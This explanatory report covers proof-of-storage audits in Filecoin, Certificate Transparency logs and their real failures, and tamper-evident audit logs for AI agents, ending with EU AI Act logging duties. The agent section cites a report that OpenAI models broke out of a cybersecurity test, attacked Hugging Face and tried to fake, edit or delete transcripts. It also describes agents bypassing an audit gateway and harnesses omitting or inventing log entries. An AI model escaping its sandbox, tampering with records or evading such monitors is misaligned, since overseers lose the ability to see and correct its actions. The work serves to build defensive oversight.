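Sealing suits archives, but a website or a model in daily use needs immediate access to its files. In May 2025 the network launched a lighter scheme. The non-profit Filecoin Foundation's *Introducing Proof of Data Possession (PDP)* presents it as a way to audit frequently used data. The name resembles the provable data possession of Ateniese and colleagues, but the scheme uses hash trees instead of tags.

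The provider keeps the file in its original form, builds a Merkle tree over its 32-byte pieces, called leaves, and posts the root on the blockchain. A program on the blockchain uses a random number from drand to select leaves. The provider posts those leaves with their paths, and the program checks them against the root.

Filecoin Foundation puts the data needed per challenge at 160 bytes, whatever the size of the file. That can't include the paths, because a one-terabyte file has about 31 billion leaves and each path takes up 1,120 bytes. It does match the size of five leaves. A daily audit that samples five leaves has a 41% chance of detecting the loss of a tenth of the file and a 5% chance of detecting the loss of 1%. Over a month of daily audits, the chance of detecting a 1% loss rises to 78%. Detecting a loss that small reliably in a single day's audit would take a much larger sample.

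Filecoin's service specification sets a proving period of one day. The provider must submit its proof in a window at the end of the period, and it earns nothing for a day it misses. At the listed price of 2.5 dollars per TiB per month (in a currency designed to track the dollar), a missed day costs the provider about eight cents per TiB. Filecoin Onchain Cloud's *Filecoin Warm Storage Service* also lists penalties for repeated faults and a number of faults after which payments end.

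The rules also stop a provider from escaping a challenge by changing the data. A deletion takes effect only when the period ends, so the provider can still be challenged on everything it held at the start. A newly added file can first be challenged in the next period.

The lighter scheme doesn't guarantee that copies are separate. Three providers that store the same file have the same root and the same leaves, so all three can pass audits using one copy. An audit shows that the provider has the sampled leaves or can get them from someone who does. Clients can restore the guarantee by encrypting each copy with a different key and keeping the keys from the providers. Providers have much less reason to attempt the generation attack, because the payments come from the client, and a provider that poses as its own client would only be paying itself.

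| | Sealed sectors | Lighter scheme |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider stores | A separate encoded replica for each promised copy | The original file |
| Daily sample | 10 positions in every sector | 160 bytes of data per challenge |
| What the provider posts | One SNARK for many sectors | Leaves and their hash paths |
| Time to answer | 40 minutes after the random number appears | A window at the end of each one-day period |
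| Cost of a missed proof | Lost block rewards, then fees | No pay for that day |
| Evidence of separate copies | Yes | No |

Both schemes rely on elliptic curves. Filecoin's SNARKs use curves with pairings, and drand's random numbers are signatures on the same kind of curve. Anyone who could compute discrete logarithms on such a curve could forge the SNARKs and predict every future challenge. Until researchers know how far the recently reported weaknesses in 256-bit curves extend, recently passed checks are weaker evidence than they were. The lighter scheme is less exposed because its paths rely only on SHA-256, but it still needs a random source that a cheater can't predict.

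### Size and fault record

In its review of 2025, Filecoin calls itself the world's largest decentralised storage network, but it mostly gives figures for use and doesn't report total capacity or a fault rate. During the first months of testing Filecoin Onchain Cloud, a set of services built around the lighter scheme, more than 170 accounts made nearly 4,000 deals with over 30 providers. Elsewhere, the review gives a figure of about 8,000 storage deals, paid for in test currency. Filecoin Foundation (2026) dates the launch of Filecoin Onchain Cloud to 18 November 2025 and reports that an Internet Archive project has stored more than a petabyte of government documents on the wider network.

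None of these numbers measures how often providers lose data. *PDP Explorer*, a public tool, lists faults for the lighter scheme, so clients can check a provider's record and compare its fault rate with others. The fault rate is only a rough guide to data loss. A fault means that no valid proof arrived in time, perhaps because of a power cut, and a provider that has lost a little data may pass its checks for weeks.

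### When old answers help a prover cheat

A provider can use the public record of an audit in place of its own storage. For example, once a leaf has appeared on the blockchain, the provider could delete its own copy and read the leaf from the chain whenever a challenge selects it again. *Adaptively Secure Blockchain-Aided Decentralized Storage Networks* (Su, Tamagawa and colleagues, 2025; last revised October 2026) studies this kind of offloading and demonstrates it in controlled experiments.

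Their proposed fix combines three tools:

- proofs of replication
- functions that take a minimum time to compute however many processors the prover has
- SNARKs that hide the data and that nobody can adapt into a new proof

The combination provably guarantees separate copies under certain cryptographic and timing assumptions. The proof also requires a limit on the total evidence the network publishes, because a long enough record could replace a large part of the file.

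The more information audits publish about a file, the more of it a prover can delete and still pass. Publishing five leaves a day adds up to about 58 KB a year, which is negligible for a one-terabyte file. Each answer in the matrix audit of Anthoine and colleagues contains about 2.6 MB of information about a file of that size. If a verifier published 16 of those answers a day, the prover could delete about 1.5% of the file after a year and still pass. An auditor can prevent this by keeping the answers private or by publishing only a SNARK that hides the data.

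### What a company with one model could use

A company can reuse several parts of Filecoin's design almost unchanged to check a frozen model. It can publish the root of the weights when it freezes them and agree with an outsider that, for example, the drand number for noon on the first of each month will select 460 blocks. Neither side can then choose an easy challenge, and anyone can later check that the company answered for the right blocks. The two parties don't pay blockchain fees for each byte, so they have no reason to limit the sample to five leaves.

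They also need a rule for missed deadlines. If the company can report a technical problem and ask for a new random number, it can keep doing so until it gets one that lets it pass. With 30 excused retries, a company that has lost 1% of the file would have about a one-in-four chance of passing. Each missed audit must therefore stay on the record as a miss, even if the company passes the next one.

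The deadline can be a day or more, which leaves time to read from slow archive storage. Even a short deadline can't show that the weights are on the company's own premises, because the company can fetch 460 blocks from a distant data centre in seconds.

Filecoin uses deposits, fees and rewards for disputes because it pays strangers to store data. It uses sealing because those strangers could otherwise collect several payments for one copy, or payments for data they can generate at will. A company that stores one model for itself has no reason to cheat in either way. If it can rebuild the exact weights from something smaller, such as an original model and an adapter, it still has the model.

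Separate copies matter if the company promises a backup. Sealing could show that a second replica exists, but it is simpler for the outsider to encrypt the backup under a key the company doesn't have. The company then can't produce the backup's blocks from its working copy. As with sentinels, the outsider has to process the whole terabyte, and the company needs the outsider's key to restore the backup.

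## Certificate Transparency: append-only logs and what one flipped bit did

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to the bank's domain. Companies called certification authorities issue certificates. If an authority makes a mistake or an intruder breaks into it, someone else may obtain a certificate for the bank and impersonate it. Andrew Ayer, who runs the certificate monitoring service Cert Spotter, recalls in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) that false certificates used to go mostly unnoticed.

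Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for ones they never ordered, though the logs don't prevent false certificates from being issued. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies how the logs work. Chrome and Apple's browsers accept a certificate only if it comes with receipts from several logs, and Chrome's rules now require certificate authorities to log every certificate, according to DigiCert, an authority that also runs logs.

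A log operator who could quietly remove an entry could hide a false certificate, so outsiders must be able to check that the log only grows. The operator is the prover, and the verifiers are browsers and *monitors*, which are services such as Cert Spotter that download and check the log's entries.

### Tree heads and the two proofs

A log is a Merkle tree with one certificate in each leaf. When the operator accepts a certificate, it returns a signed receipt promising to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed time. The operator periodically signs a *tree head*, which contains the time, the number of entries and the root. Signing commits the operator to every entry counted in the tree head, so two signed tree heads with the same number of entries must have the same root.

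For a log of four entries with hashes h1 to h4, the operator builds the same tree as for the four-block file described earlier, with h12 and h34 under the root. The operator then signs a tree head with size 4 and root h1234.

Three more entries then arrive, bringing the total to seven. Under the specification, the left part of a tree takes the largest power of two smaller than the number of entries, so four entries go on the left and three on the right. The right part splits again into two and one.

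| Hash | Made from |
|---|---|
| h1234 | h12 and h34, as before |
| h56 | h5 and h6 |
| h567 | h56 and h7 |
| New root | h1234 and h567 |

An *inclusion proof* is the path of an entry. For entry 5, the operator sends h6, h7 and h1234. The verifier calculates h5, h56, h567 and the root in turn, then compares that root with the signed root.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer tree begins with all the entries of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. For the trees of four and seven entries, the proof is the single hash h567. The verifier already has h1234, the old root, so it hashes h1234 with h567 and compares the result with the new root.

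If the operator replaced entry 2 before signing the new tree head, the hash of the left part of the tree would change, and so would the new root. To pass the check, the operator would need a value that gives this new root when hashed with the old h1234. Finding one would mean finding a hash collision.

The proof is longer when the old tree isn't a single subtree of the new one. A verifier who last saw the log at six entries holds a root made from h1234 and h56. The operator sends h1234, h56 and h7. The verifier hashes h1234 with h56 to check the old root, then hashes h56 with h7 to get h567, and h1234 with h567 to check the new root. Because both calculations use the same h1234 and h56, the first six entries must be the same in both trees.

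The specification also puts one byte in front of the data when hashing an entry and a different byte when hashing a pair of hashes. Without this difference, an operator could present a pair of hashes from inside the tree as an entry.

### Proofs for large logs

In a log of n entries, an inclusion proof has at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, and a consistency proof has at most one more. Cloudflare Radar lists about 1.5 billion entries for Yeti 2024, a DigiCert log. At 32 bytes per hash, an inclusion proof for that log takes at most 992 bytes and a consistency proof at most 1,024.

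*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) introduced this way of proving consistency. Many earlier logs were *hash chains*, in which each hash covers the new entry and the hash before it. A chain exposes tampering, but to check an entry, a verifier has to go through every link between it and the newest hash. In a log of 80 million events, that is 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB. Crosby and Wallach's prototype proved that an entry was in a log of that size with 3,100 bytes. Each proof includes the path to the entry and the path to the newest event, and a path in a tree of that size has at most 27 hashes. On one processor core, the prototype handled 1,750 events per second, or 10,500 when other hardware made the signatures.

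Short proofs matter because somebody has to check them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will audit a tree head can tamper with the events under it. Auditors don't each have to check every tree head, as long as at least one honest auditor checks each one. An auditor who has checked that a new tree head extends the old one can discard the old one, so following a log for years takes almost no storage.

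### Different histories for different people

An operator can pass all these checks while keeping two versions of its log. Suppose it works with a corrupt authority that has issued a false certificate for the bank. The operator shows the victims' browsers a tree that contains the false certificate, and shows the bank and the monitors a tree that leaves it out. Both trees only grow, and every proof in each is correct. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't detect such a *split view* and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

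The victims and the monitors could expose the operator by comparing tree heads. Two signed tree heads with the same size but different roots prove to anyone that the operator was dishonest. If the sizes differ, the verifiers can demand a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce. Crosby and Wallach suggest that clients pass the tree heads they receive to several auditors, or that the operator publish them where everyone sees the same one.

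This would work only if browsers reported what they see, and they would learn of a split only afterwards. With co-signing, the comparison happens before a tree head is used. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes independent parties called *witnesses*, each of which remembers the last tree head it signed for a log. A witness signs a new tree head only after checking a consistency proof from the last one. Browsers and other users of the log can then reject tree heads that too few witnesses have signed.

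One honest witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but preventing a split view takes a quorum. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and users require 11 signatures. Two conflicting tree heads would need 22 signatures between them, so at least seven witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would not do. Witnesses don't check what the entries say; monitors do that.

Witnessing is still at an early stage. The project placed 15 purpose-built devices with custodians around the world, but one team, TrustFabric, is behind all of them. In 2026 transparency.dev was running staging witnesses and still preparing one for production. IPng, an independent operator, was at the same stage according to its *Certificate Transparency* page, and had tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs. IPng publishes both a post-quantum key and a 256-bit elliptic-curve key for its witnesses. This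 is a sensible precaution because anyone who could forge an operator's signature could create a split view without the operator's help.

A draft internet standard by Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), *Merkle Tree Certificates*, builds the log into the certificates. Each authority keeps a log of what it has issued and certifies everything in the tree by signing the tree head. The design's announcement, *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)*, adds *mirrors*, which co-sign tree heads and keep a copy of the entries. If an authority shows two versions of its log, each mirror stays with the one it saw first. Browsers would accept only versions co-signed by a quorum of mirrors, and monitors could read any such version.

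### One bit in Yeti 2022

Everything so far concerns operators who cheat. The best-documented failure of a log involved an operator who didn't.

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter raised an alert about Yeti 2022, another DigiCert log. Cert Spotter had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and calculated a root that differed from the one DigiCert had signed for that size. Ayer reported the mismatch the next morning, and Google's Chrome team had seen it too. Later that day he traced the problem to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was not in the tree.

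DigiCert then reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before DigiCert signed the tree head. Ayer checked this by calculating the correct hash, flipping each of its 256 bits in turn, and looking for the results in the tree. He found a match when he flipped the lowest bit of the first byte. That byte should have been 183 but was 182 in the tree. He told the mailing list for log operators and browser makers that a hardware error, from a cosmic ray or something similar, was more likely than a software bug.

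DigiCert had the correct entry and knew exactly which bit was wrong, but neither possible repair would work:

- It could change the entry to fit the wrong hash. That would require finding an input that produces a given SHA-256 output, which nobody knows how to do.
- It could correct the hash. That would change the root for every size from that entry onwards, and DigiCert had already signed some of those roots. Signing a second root for the same size is exactly what a cheating operator would do.

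Every monitor that rebuilt the tree from the log's entries would get a root that didn't match the log's own, for as long as the log existed. Nobody could check the receipt for the damaged entry either, because a browser would look for the correct hash, which wasn't in the tree.

In O'Brien (2021), *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, Google announced that Chrome would retire the log on 21 July and said there was no evidence that DigiCert was at fault. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, an announcement about an earlier DigiCert log, explains that Chrome's team responds to nearly every incident as though the operator had acted deliberately. A browser that accepted "a bit flipped" as an excuse would have to accept it from a dishonest operator as well.

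Web users did not notice the loss of Yeti 2022 because other logs held the same kind of evidence. Browsers required two to five receipts per certificate, depending on how long the certificate was valid, and at least one had to come from a log still in good standing. Receipts that a retired log had issued earlier still counted towards the total.

A spot check would almost certainly have missed the one damaged entry. Ayer found it because his monitor downloads them all.

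### Nessie 2024 and Oak 2022

DigiCert lost another log, Nessie 2024, to a flipped bit in May 2023. The bit was in the public key of the certificate in entry 65,051,339, and it had flipped before DigiCert hashed the entry. The tree therefore matched the damaged entry, and a monitor that only recalculated the root would have found nothing wrong. A monitor could detect the error only by comparing the entry with the *precertificate*, the version that the certificate authority had signed, which the log keeps beside the entry.

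In *Handing random bitflips*, a developer writing as haydentherapper explains why this kind of damage is also permanent. Changing the entry would change the tree, and changing the precertificate would break the authority's signature. But if the bit flips in a stored entry after the operator has hashed it, the operator can correct the entry, because the tree is still right. Chrome retired Nessie 2024 on 30 May 2023.

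*Oak 2022* (Gable, 2022) describes a repairable failure in a log that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, ran under that name. In December 2021, staff split the log's database into several parts, and some rows went missing in the process. While they were missing, the log accepted certificates it already had as if they were new and stored them with new timestamps. The old entries then pointed to the new rows, so anyone who requested those entries received the wrong timestamp.

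Nobody noticed for more than three months. Most monitors check each new entry once as a log grows. This prevents an operator from hiding an entry by erasing it later, because the monitors have already seen it. Gable concedes that it would not stop an operator from giving the monitors the true entry and later giving everybody else a false one. Let's Encrypt's own monitoring tool had submitted most of the duplicates as a test, but it was not programmed to report an error when the log accepted them.

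To find the damage, Let's Encrypt staff read 160 million entries in just under eight hours. They found 3,483 with timestamps out of order, compared them with Google's mirror of the log, and found that 370 were corrupted. Within days they had restored the originals from the mirror. The signed roots had always been correct, so the restored entries matched them again.

| | Yeti 2022 | Nessie 2024 | Oak 2022 |
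|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | One bit in an entry's hash | One bit in an entry's public key | Wrong timestamps in 370 entries |
| Time of the damage | Before DigiCert signed the root | Before DigiCert hashed the entry | After Let's Encrypt signed the root |
| Signed root fits the original data | No | No | Yes |
| Result | Chrome retired the log | Chrome retired the log | Let's Encrypt restored the entries |

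*Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair* (Stradling, 2026) reports a more recent and still milder fault. In March 2026, requests for a group of 256 entries in a log run by the authority Sectigo began to fail. The entries were intact, but the database index used to find them was damaged. Rebuilding it took almost 23 hours, and within two weeks the new index was damaged too. The errors stopped when Sectigo moved the log to different hardware.

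### Twenty-three failures

In a 2025 talk, *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 log failures since 2016. Sixteen were fatal, meaning the log had to close.

| Kind of failure | Number | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The operator issued a receipt but never added the certificate | 6 | 6 |
| The operator added certificates later than promised | 5 | 0 |
| The log was unavailable for several days | 5 | 3 |
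| A signed tree head was inconsistent with the log | 4 | 4 |
| Loss of data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry was inconsistent | 1 | 1 |
| Somebody obtained the log's private key | 1 | 1 |

Ayer attributes two log failures to cosmic rays, presumably Yeti 2022 and Nessie 2024. Only one failure came from a security breach. Ayer notes that the proofs exist to catch malicious operators, but logs usually break them through innocent mistakes.

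The most common cause of failure was the delay between issuing a receipt and adding the certificate to the tree. An operator that issues receipts first can fall behind or miss some certificates. Ayer attributes six failures to this delay and suspects it in four more. *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2025 in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2025) reports one example, in which an overloaded database dropped certificates that DigiCert had already issued receipts for. Chrome's own checks found receipts with no matching entries.

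Another six failures came from storing the log in a general-purpose database, which is hard to restore after a fault. Two came from fragile configuration, such as using the same signing key for a test log and a real one. The remaining three came from a mistake in manual administration, an operator with too few resources, and the security breach.

Ayer recommends issuing a receipt only after signing and storing a tree head that includes the certificate. He also recommends keeping the data in numbered files that never change, and using software that refuses to start a second log with the same key. He estimates that these measures would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. The causes they address account for exactly 18 failures, so those 18 do not include the bit flips.

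Newer logs use a design that Valsorda proposed in 2023, which removes the delay between issuing a receipt for a certificate and adding the certificate to the log (Let's Encrypt, 2025). It also serves the tree in fixed pieces called tiles. Let's Encrypt reports that these logs are much cheaper to run and available more of the time.

### Copies, and a check before signing

Since hashes can't repair damage, a log also needs copies of its entries. In September 2022 DigiCert reported that the databases of some other Yeti logs had failed beyond recovery, and Chrome retired those logs (DeBlasio, 2022, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*). Anyone who had kept a signed tree head could still have checked whether a copy of the entries was genuine, but could not have rebuilt the entries from its 32-byte root hash.

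Anyone who has a tree head can check a copy of the log against it, no matter who supplied the copy. Let's Encrypt could have taken Oak's 370 entries from a stranger and checked them against the tree. This makes mirrors easy to add, since nobody has to trust them. An operator that closes a log in an orderly way can leave a copy behind. The operators of Tuscolo 2025h2 planned to place that log in the Internet Archive before shutting it down, according to *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026).

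Restoring an ordinary backup can make things worse for a log that is still growing. If the operator restores last night's copy and carries on, the log loses today's entries, and the next tree head will be inconsistent with those signed today. The documentation for Sunlight, software for the newer kind of log, therefore warns that the storage must never lose a write or return to an earlier state. A backup has to include every entry up to the last signed tree head, or the operator has to fill the gap from a mirror before signing again.

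Data left out of the tree is easier to repair. In 2025 Cloudflare discovered that some entries in its Raio logs lacked part of the chain of certificates leading back to a trusted authority. Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, explains that Cloudflare could rewrite this field because the tree didn't cover it. For the same reason, a dishonest operator could rewrite it without changing the tree.

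Yeti 2022 and Nessie 2024 needed a check before signing, because mirrors and the erasure codes used for archived files would have preserved the mistake in each log. An operator can have a second machine read each new entry back from storage, hash it again and compare the two roots before signing. This would have caught the flip in Yeti. For Nessie, the second machine would also have had to compare the entry with the authority's precertificate, since hashing a damaged entry twice gives the same wrong hash. Entries are small, so these checks add little work.

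A company that freezes a model takes the same irreversible step when it gives an outsider the root hash of the weights. If a bit flips while the company is copying the file or building the tree, the true weights will never match that root, and the outsider won't be able to tell a later correction from a substitution. Before handing over the root, the company should have two machines read the weights from separate storage and build the tree independently. It should also keep a second copy of the weights. If a block is later damaged, the company can find the bad 4,096 bytes by comparing hashes from the root down, then check the replacement against the root before restoring it.

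## Audit logs of AI agents: unaltered records and missing ones

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, send email and hand tasks to other agents, sometimes thousands of times in one job. If a coding agent deletes a company's main database, the company will want to know which command ran, what prompted it and whether a person approved it. The evidence is a log, usually written by the software that runs the agent.

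An agent's audit log is weaker evidence than a certificate log because an agent's email can arrive without anyone asking for a receipt. Browsers ask for a receipt with each certificate, and a receipt with no matching entry is evidence that the log's operator left the certificate out. The agent may also interfere with the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts.

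### What Agent Flight Recorder stores

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that intercepts an agent's tool calls and stores each action as an event with eight fields.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed |
| Policy | The rules the software checked, their version and the verdict |
| Approval | Who approved the action, when, and what text they saw |
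| Execution | The exact command or call that ran |
| Effects | The result, the change or the error |
| Context | Hashes of the documents the agent had used, and whether it was working on a test or a live system |
| Code | Hashes of the agent program and its tools |
| Delegation | Which agent asked for the action, and with what authority |

Recording the intent separately from the execution shows whether the command that ran was the one the model proposed. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some model providers forbid logging it.

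The eight fields form the event's *payload*, which the recorder can encrypt and store separately. The log itself holds a short record for each event, with a sequence number, the time, the tool's name and the payload's hash. Three steps protect these records:

1. A hash chain links the records in order.
2. After every 100 events, the recorder builds a Merkle tree over their records. Each batch of 100 is called an *epoch*.
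3. It hashes the tree's root M_t together with the previous epoch's result, R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}), and posts R_t on a public blockchain. This is the *anchor*.

To show that an event is in the log, the operator supplies its record, a path of seven hashes and the previous epoch's result. The path and the previous result together take up 256 bytes. The verifier computes R_t and compares it with the anchor, without seeing the payload.

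An auditor who needs the content of three events out of a thousand can get just those three. The recorder derives a key for each epoch from one master secret, and a key for each event from the epoch's key. The operator gives the auditor the three event keys, and the auditor decrypts the payloads and checks that their hashes match the records. An event key does not reveal any other key, but anyone who obtains an epoch's key, for instance through a court order, can read all 100 events in that epoch.

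In tests with 10,000 synthetic events, ordinary logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, while the full system took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes. The system therefore adds about 27 microseconds per event, although Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the full 48 as added time. Building the tree and signing the anchor take about 30 milliseconds at the end of each epoch. Most tool calls read a disk or contact a server, so these delays would be hardly noticeable.

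### Why a chain needs an outside anchor

Suppose the log records that the agent read a file, deleted a database and sent a report. If the operator erases only the record of the deletion, the last record still contains the missing record's hash, and anyone who checks the chain will find the gap. But the operator can also renumber the last record, link it to the first and hash it again, which leaves a shorter chain in which every link is correct. At the prototype's speed, rebuilding a log of 100,000 events takes about five seconds. Signing the log doesn't prevent this if the operator holds the signing key.

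A Merkle tree on the operator's own machine has the same weakness, as Zhang (2026) concedes in *Right to History*, which describes another recorder for agents.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with their log at ten positions and counted how often each layer of protection detected it.

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
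| Delete an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap two events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Present a different, newly built chain | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the last event because no later record contains that event's hash. The bottom row matters most when the operator is dishonest. Without anchors, the recorder had nothing to compare the new chain with, so it accepted every forgery.

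An anchor covers only the log entries made before the operator posts it. Anyone who takes over the machine can still rewrite later entries, so frequent anchoring is safer but costs more. The costs below are for 100,000 events at one event per second. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much computation each anchor uses and assumed typical fees.

| Events per anchor | Time left open to rewriting | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network that settles on Ethereum |
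|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

A blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. Everyone also reads the same anchored hashes, so the operator can't show different histories to different people. If a company and its auditor have agreed on terms in advance, the company can send the auditor the newest hash every hour. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler in that case.

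The operator still has to keep the payloads. Someone also has to check that anchors arrive on time, because the operator could delay one while editing the log.

### NovaFabric and aiAuthZ

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that packs a whole agent run into one sealed file. The seal consists of a signature, a timestamp from an outside service and an entry in an append-only log that independent witnesses co-sign. Verification rejected all three kinds of tampering tested, but anyone who holds the signing key can seal a false record. The signatures also use a 256-bit elliptic curve, so forging them may now be easier than intended. Sealing is still optional in the October version, *NovaFabric* (2026), which reports that older releases could accept a genuine timestamp for a file it didn't belong to.

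*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the log on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. A gateway there allows or denies each tool call and adds the decision to a hash chain. This protects the log from the agent, but Kodathala notes that a privileged person on the gateway's side could still rewrite the whole database, and only an outside anchor would reveal the change.

aiAuthZ can also erase private content without breaking the chain. Each entry's hash covers the decision and a hash of the content, but not the encrypted content itself. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted content, keeps the entry and logs the erasure. An auditor can still check every link and see that the gateway allowed a particular call, but can no longer read the message. A short message may remain guessable from its hash, unless the log mixes a random number into the hash and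 erases that number with the content.

### Events that nobody wrote down

Anchoring, signing and chaining protect only the entries a log contains. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system does not aim for completeness, so an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in the log. Sequence numbers don't reveal the omission, because the recorder numbers only the events it receives.

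Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that this limit applies to any log kept by the party under audit, assuming that the party may leave actions out but never invents any. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent to outsiders in March, and the agent's log shows two emails, A and B, both approved. The log would look the same whether the agent sent only those two or also sent a third, unapproved email that the firm left out.

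| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | A and B | A, B and C |
| Emails a person approved | A and B | A and B |
| The agent's log | A and B | A and B |
| Hashes, signatures and anchors of the log | Valid | Valid, and identical to those in World 1 |
| The mail gateway's log | A and B | A, B and C |
| Is the firm's claim true? | Yes | No |

An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same evidence in both worlds, so must reach the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, so "undecidable" is the only verdict that is never wrong. This holds for any such log in which every recorded email was approved, because the log could always omit an unapproved one. Better cryptography doesn't help, because the firm can anchor an incomplete log as easily as a complete one.

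The gateway's log settles the question, because every outgoing email has to pass through the gateway and the people who run the agent don't control it. If the log shows email C and a complete list of approvals has none for C, the claim that every email was approved is false. One such email refutes the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that covers every email sent.

Zhao also describes a hypothetical case in which the agent's log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email stays undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

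Real systems leave gaps in their logs for ordinary reasons. NovaFabric drops events when its storage buffer is full so that logging does not stall the agent. In ten test scenarios, it recorded every expected model call but only about 65% of the expected evidence streams. When Kodathala left two agents' built-in tools switched on beside the aiAuthZ gateway, the model used those tools for the sensitive action without going through the gateway. To prevent this, aiAuthZ can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, and keep passwords and keys on the gateway's side.

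### Twenty-eight false records

Zhao cites *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a log's own protection against false entries. The paper studied *harnesses*, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools and record what happened. Dai, Yang and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of a coding harness called aider, then altered aider so that it wrote false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced, but all 28 logs passed the hash chain check.

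That result was certain in advance, since a chain hashes whatever the harness gives it. In the more informative half of the experiment, Dai and colleagues also kept a ledger outside the harness. One program logged every message to and from the model, and another logged every process the agent started and every file it changed. Comparing this ledger with the harness's log exposed all 28 falsehoods. Entries found only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's log, and entries found only in the harness's log had been invented.

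Because Dai and colleagues had planted the errors themselves, they went on to harder tests. They wrote the comparison rules before a new set of runs with another company's model, then altered 66 of the resulting logs in one place each. The comparison caught 64 of them and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier set, it caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions planned beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. Most of those flagged logs contained a final tool result that was never sent back to the model, so the ledger of messages had no copy of it.

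People and models did worse when they had only the harness's log. By majority vote, groups of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones as altered. One model flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the unaltered ones.

The comparison also found omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls, and its log omits both the reply and the rejection. Because of this and one similar fault, the logs of 19 of its 28 runs in the new set are missing tool calls. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a log an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

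The reliability of a ledger outside the harness still depends on who operates it. Dai and colleagues ran the ledger themselves and checked it against the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, which matched byte for byte. A company that runs its agents on its own model is also the model provider, so it controls both copies. An auditor of such a company would need to operate the logging point or get records from parties the agent dealt with, such as a bank or an email provider.

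Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest another approach for future work, which is to run the tool gateway in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected part of a processor that can report which code it has loaded. An auditor could then check that the gateway runs a published program that logs every call. The company would still have to show that the agent cannot bypass the gateway.

### What EU law requires

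Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of ..." throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, and some safety-related products. The systems must be able to record events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation.

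Article 12 requires logs of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, to record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for other systems, so it doesn't specify which of an agent's actions a log must contain.

Under Article 19, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, says the same minimum applies to organisations that use a high-risk system.

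These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The storage duties are postponed along with the recording duty, because the amended text quoted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* defers the whole group of sections that contains these articles.

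Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 requires tamper evidence. They don't mention hashes, signatures, outside anchors or a second record, and an ordinary database that its administrator can edit could satisfy the wording of Article 12. Technical standards may ask for more. Zhao reports that in September 2026 an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. A draft internet standard on agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records but creates no legal duty.

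## Published model weights: signatures, and proofs that the running model matches

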